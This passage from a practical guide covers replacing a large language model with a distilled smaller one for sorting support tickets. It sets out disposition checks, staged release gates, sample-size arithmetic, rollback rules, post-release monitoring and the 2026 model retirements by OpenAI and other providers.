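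The disposition check also needs a comparison with a student trained on the same inputs but with answers from people or an unrelated model. Without it, the company can't tell whether a shift came from the teacher or from training in general. If the software shows token probabilities, they are also worth checking, because they can reveal a shift before it appears in the answers. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the model almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand training steps, but the probability it gave the word was already rising.

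If a check fails, going back to an earlier checkpoint may not help much. In the runs by Cao and colleagues where refusals weakened, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. Distilling from the original model is a better first attempt at restoring lost refusals or instruction following. The company then has to rerun both the failed check and the task test, because the repair changes the weights again.

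## Releasing the smaller model and keeping it under review

The ticket company's trained model sorted 92.5% of 600 test tickets correctly, slightly more than the larger model. Even if it also passes the checks outside its task, it hasn't yet handled a ticket while a customer was waiting. The company should therefore hand the work over in stages and decide before each stage what would make it return work to the larger model.

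### Four gates

| Gate | What happens | What it can newly reveal | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | The release version sorts 600 recent tickets that nobody has used for testing | Damage since the last test, for example from quantising the model | The interval for the loss reaches 5 points |
| Shadow run, one week | The smaller model sorts every live ticket, but the larger model still decides where each one goes | Inputs missing from the test set, slow or failed calls | The models disagree on more than 13% of tickets, or the loss interval reaches 5 points |
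| 5% live, one week | The smaller model decides where 250 tickets a day go | How agents and customers react | Agents redirect 35 of the first 250 tickets, or the week's error rate is reliably above the larger model's |
| 25%, 50%, then all, a week each | The smaller model takes a growing share | Rare faults | The week's error rate is reliably above the larger model's |

The final run needs new tickets because the company has already scored several versions on the earlier 600, and the best of several scores usually overstates performance a little. The run should test the exact system customers will use, including the prompt, the checkpoint, the list of permitted answers and the screen that sends suspected battery reports to the larger model.

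In a shadow run, the smaller model answers real traffic, but nobody acts on its answers. That traffic can include a forwarded chain of emails, a photo with no text, or a question about a product launched that week. At 0.4 cents a call, a week of 35,000 tickets costs $140.

Comparing the two models' answers on live tickets can reveal a problem before anyone labels a ticket. In the final test run, the models gave different answers on 61 of 600 tickets, or about 10%. If they differ on 14% of live tickets, either the live tickets are unlike the test tickets or something in the live setup is wrong. People then label a random 300 of the roughly 3,600 disagreements, which takes about five hours. This measures the loss in accuracy to within about 1.1 points either way, compared with 2.5 points in the final test run.

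Speed under load needs a separate test, because an outage might bring 600 tickets in ten minutes and the shadow week may not include an outage. Replaying old tickets at that rate shows whether the model can keep up. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes the same order of work for a tuned 7-billion-weight model running on eight graphics processors. The team simulated heavy use on a pre-production server, then ran a live A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, before releasing the model to everyone.

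A shadow run can't show how people react. If support staff notice several misrouted tickets, they may stop trusting the categories and reread everything, which slows them down even when the model is right. A model that drafts replies may write friendly messages that answer less, so customers write back more often. If the smaller model asks a customer a question during the shadow run, the customer never sees it and can't reply. This limitation matters even more for an AI agent that works in many steps, because every step after the first follows from what the larger model did.

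*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a distilled model with 8 billion weights that was more accurate than its teacher by blinded expert judgement. However, all the results came from replaying recorded cases, and the model wasn't yet serving customers. The paper calls a live A/B test the true test of quality, because prompt caching, the mix of traffic and what happens downstream all affect cost, correctness and speed. The reference answers also came from a single professional scheduler.

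### How long the 5% share has to run

Suppose the smaller model's live error rate is 11% and the larger model's is 8%, the 3-point loss that the company first measured. The live share gives each model different tickets, so the company compares two separate error rates. The smaller model needs this many tickets for an 80% chance of revealing the loss:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.08 × 0.92 × 5/95) / 0.03² ≈ 890

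The factor 5/95 appears because the larger model sorts 19 tickets for each one the smaller model sorts, so the larger model's error rate is known much more precisely. At 250 tickets a day, 890 tickets take less than four days, though a full week is better because weekend tickets may differ. A company with 500 tickets a day would send the smaller model only 25 and wait five weeks. Even the larger company would need nearly four weeks to detect a 1-point loss.

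These figures assume that agents redirect every misrouted ticket. If they redirect only 60% and answer the rest themselves, the visible error rates are 6.6% and 4.8%, and the smaller model needs about 1,550 tickets, or six days. Randomly assigning customers to a model is also safer than randomly assigning individual tickets, because a customer who writes three times about one fault then gets the same model each time.

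The 5% share receives too few battery reports to test the rule for them. It gets about five a day, so if the screen misses 2%, the smaller model will sort about one every ten days by itself. The company has to test the rule on its separate battery tickets.

The later stages are mainly for finding rare faults. A fault that affects one ticket in 5,000 has about a 30% chance of appearing in a week when the smaller model handles 5% of tickets, and about an 83% chance when it handles 25%.

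### Writing down how to go back

The ticket company's first rule for going back to the larger model is for emergencies, and it applies if agents redirect 35 or more of the first 250 tickets. If the smaller model is as good as it was in testing, agents would be expected to redirect about 19, and the chance of 35 or more is below one in a thousand. The second rule is slower and waits for the planned number of tickets. Failed calls need a third rule that software can apply by itself, which sends a ticket to the larger model if the call to the smaller one fails.

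Switching back to the larger model should take one change to a setting, and somebody should test that change before the release. The company has to keep the larger model's prompt, account and usage limits in place, which is easy to forget once the bill has fallen. Each ticket's record should show which model sorted it. Then, if the company finds a fault after a week of sending 5% of tickets to the smaller model, it can have the larger model re-sort all 1,750 of them for about $53.

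### Live results from companies

*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes two A/B tests of small ranking models in LinkedIn's job search. The control in both tests was search without a ranking model, where a 7-billion-weight model only retrieved matching jobs. The first ranker had 500 million weights. The second started with 600 million, and LinkedIn's team pruned it to 375 million and gave it summarised job descriptions, after which one graphics processor could score 2,000 items a second. The pruned model did better online than the first ranker, which the team attributes mainly to the design of its newer base model.

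The base model changed between the tests, so they can't show how much pruning reduced quality. Neither test included a larger ranker, so they are evidence that adding a small model helped, but weaker evidence about replacing a large one. The paper also prints a dash in place of any result that wasn't statistically significant, so readers can't tell a negligible effect from a test that was too small.

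*Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement* (2025) compared a distilled model with an undistilled one in a three-week live test. The models choose advertisements and aren't language models, but this is the kind of test a company needs.

| Model | Clicks, against the old model | Revenue per thousand views, against the old model | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
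| Old model | | | 33 ms |
| New design, not distilled | +2.67% | +1.63% | 48 ms |
| Lighter version, distilled | +2.81% | +1.69% | 43 ms |

Nearly all the gain came from the new design. Distillation closed about 60% of the offline gap between the lighter model and its teacher, but online the distilled model was only 0.14 points ahead of the undistilled one in clicks, which could easily be chance. It was also 5 milliseconds faster, which may be worth having, but the results gave little evidence that distillation would raise sales.

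Some replacements turn out worse on the measure that prompted them. Funnel's data agent finished its tasks more slowly on the model that answered each call faster. A company that had switched for speed would have had to fix its tools or return to the old model. Companies have little reason to write about releases they reversed, so the published cases probably make replacement look safer than it is.

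A release can also be partial. *LANTERN* (2025) describes a system that rates how well a person fits a job. Its team moved the rating from a model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 0.4 billion, but kept the larger model as a fallback for multilingual input. If a slice fails at any gate, the ticket company can keep that slice on the larger model and release the rest.

### Watching the model after release

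The team that finally handles a ticket is no more reliable as a label after release than it was for the evaluation set, so the company needs people to grade a sample of tickets.

The larger model can also sort 100 random tickets a day in the background, which costs $90 a month and produces about 300 disagreements. People label these, along with 100 tickets on which the models agree, to catch errors that both models make. The labeling takes about seven hours and costs about $200, and the company can then measure the monthly loss to within roughly 1.1 points. Together, these checks use about 7% of the $4,200 or so that the switch saves each month. At a company that receives only 500 tickets a day, they would use more than two thirds of the saving, so a company of that size should check once a quarter.

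Grading everything requires a small grader. *SAGE* (2026) describes one for a search service that handles more than 10,000 queries a second. The team pruned a 0.6-billion-weight model by about 40% and trained it on written reasons so that it could give its verdict in a single token. Its agreement with the 8-billion-weight judge it learned from was 0.767 on weighted kappa, and it ranked results almost identically. That judge was itself distilled from another model, so people still have to check the smallest grader against their own verdicts. Otherwise, each round of distillation can add errors that won't show up when a grader is compared only with the model it learned from.

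The company can spot some problems without labelling any tickets. It can track the share of tickets in each category, the length of messages, the share of "ask" answers, the number of product names that aren't in its catalogue, and the escalation rate. Its battery screen should send about 245 tickets a day to the larger model, give or take about 30 by chance. A jump to 400 might mean a heatwave or a faulty batch of chargers. A drop to 50 is more worrying, because the screen may have stopped working while tickets about fire hazards still arrive.

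Either model can change without anyone at the company touching the code. *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), a checklist from the technology news site Digital Matters, lists 1 December as the date Google would start sending calls for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones. In a forum post, *Fine-tuned Model Vision Capabilities Lost* (2026), a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 model accepted images on 27 January but was rejecting them within days, although the code had not changed. Running the same 200 tickets through the smaller model every night costs 80 cents and would catch a change like that by morning.

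A new version of the larger model also calls for a retest, because the company uses that model as a fallback, to handle battery questions and as the standard for judging the smaller model. If the disagreement rate jumps on the day of an upgrade, the smaller model may be no worse than before. Scoring both models on the stored test tickets shows which one's performance has changed.

Prices change too. According to the same checklist, Google doubled the price of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December. The checklist also notes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5, but that newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. The saving on the same text is therefore about 13%.

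### The closures of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that on 23 October it would remove the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models. It named a replacement base model for each. But tuning adjusts the weights of one model, and those adjustments do not transfer to a model with different weights. Customers could use the replacement untuned or start tuning again elsewhere.

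The shutdown went ahead. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off several old models, including versions of GPT-4 and o1. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the October date from its list of coming shutdowns. Batista names only base models, but OpenAI shuts down tuned versions on the same timetable as their base models, so the tuned ones almost certainly stopped too. OpenAI now also plans to shut down GPT-5.4 nano, the replacement it recommended to users of tuned GPT-4.1 nano, on 1 April 2027, little more than five months after they had to move.

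OpenAI's hosted evaluation service was due to become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November, and it was read-only by mid-November. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), written on 1 December, gives 30 November as the scheduled closing date but doesn't report that the service had gone offline. Gonzales also warns of a failure that is harder to notice, in which a test never runs but the release software still approves the release. The ticket company can guard against this by blocking any release unless its script counts exactly 600 scores.

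Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, along with every tuned model built on them. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. After the shutdown, according to the article, owners of tuned models will have no OpenAI base model to retrain on. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also brought forward the cut-off for its remaining customers to start tuning jobs, from 6 January to 15 December.

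Other providers retire models at a similar pace. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* found that only 9 of the 29 models on Microsoft's schedule from 7 December onwards had a named replacement.

### What to keep outside any provider

Some shutdowns come without warning. In an undated forum post, *All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today*, a customer described tuned models that stopped answering overnight, with the same code and keys. If this happened to the ticket company, its automatic fallback would cost about $140 a day extra. Without a fallback, 5,000 tickets a day would be left waiting.

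The company should hold its own copy of everything it would need to build another tuned model:

- every version of the prompt, stored with the application's code
- the 21,000 training tickets with their corrected labels, and a note of where each label came from
- the evaluation sets, the grading program and the past scores of each model
- the training settings, and the weights too if the student is an open model

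The larger model's answers and the people who checked them cost about $1,450, far less than the $20,000 project. But collecting the examples again could take weeks, and the larger model may have been retired by then. Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Foundry and fine-tune GPT-4o there with their existing code, which only customers who still had their data could do.

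The same applies on a smaller scale to hosted prompts, and OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts to close on 30 November. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer complained about the extra work but saw one advantage, that a provider can't retire a prompt kept in the customer's own code. The same developer warned that changing provider is a bigger job than moving a prompt, because the prompt has to be tuned again for the new model.

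### When a newer model needs no tuning

The company should score each promising new small model on its stored tickets, using a prompt that includes the rules and examples from the earlier rewrite. A run of 600 tickets costs about $2.40.

A newer model used without training can be the better choice even if it makes more errors than the tuned model. A ticket costs 4.2 cents with the tuned model. Suppose the company has to rebuild that model once a year, because providers retire base models or its categories change, and each rebuild costs $8,000 now that the data and tests exist. At 5,000 tickets a day, that adds 0.44 cents per ticket. A newer untrained model with the same 0.4-cent call is therefore cheaper overall if its error rate is below about 8.5%, one point worse than the tuned model's 7.5%. The company's original small model has an error rate of 9.5% with its best prompt and no tuning,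 so an improvement of about one point in the next generation would be enough.

GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-4.1 mini, costs less per token, but Digital Matters points out that it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost and slow the answer. Since the task only needs a one-word category, the company should turn the reasoning down and measure the cost per sorted ticket.

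How soon a tuned model loses its advantage probably depends on what it learned in tuning. Newer small models improve mostly in reasoning, so a student that mainly learned to follow long exchanges may be overtaken within a year. Private conventions, such as Booking.com's labelling rules, don't appear in public training text, so a newer model will need them in its prompt. If they are too long or subtle for a prompt, tuning is still useful, and the company is better off tuning an open model whose weights it holds.
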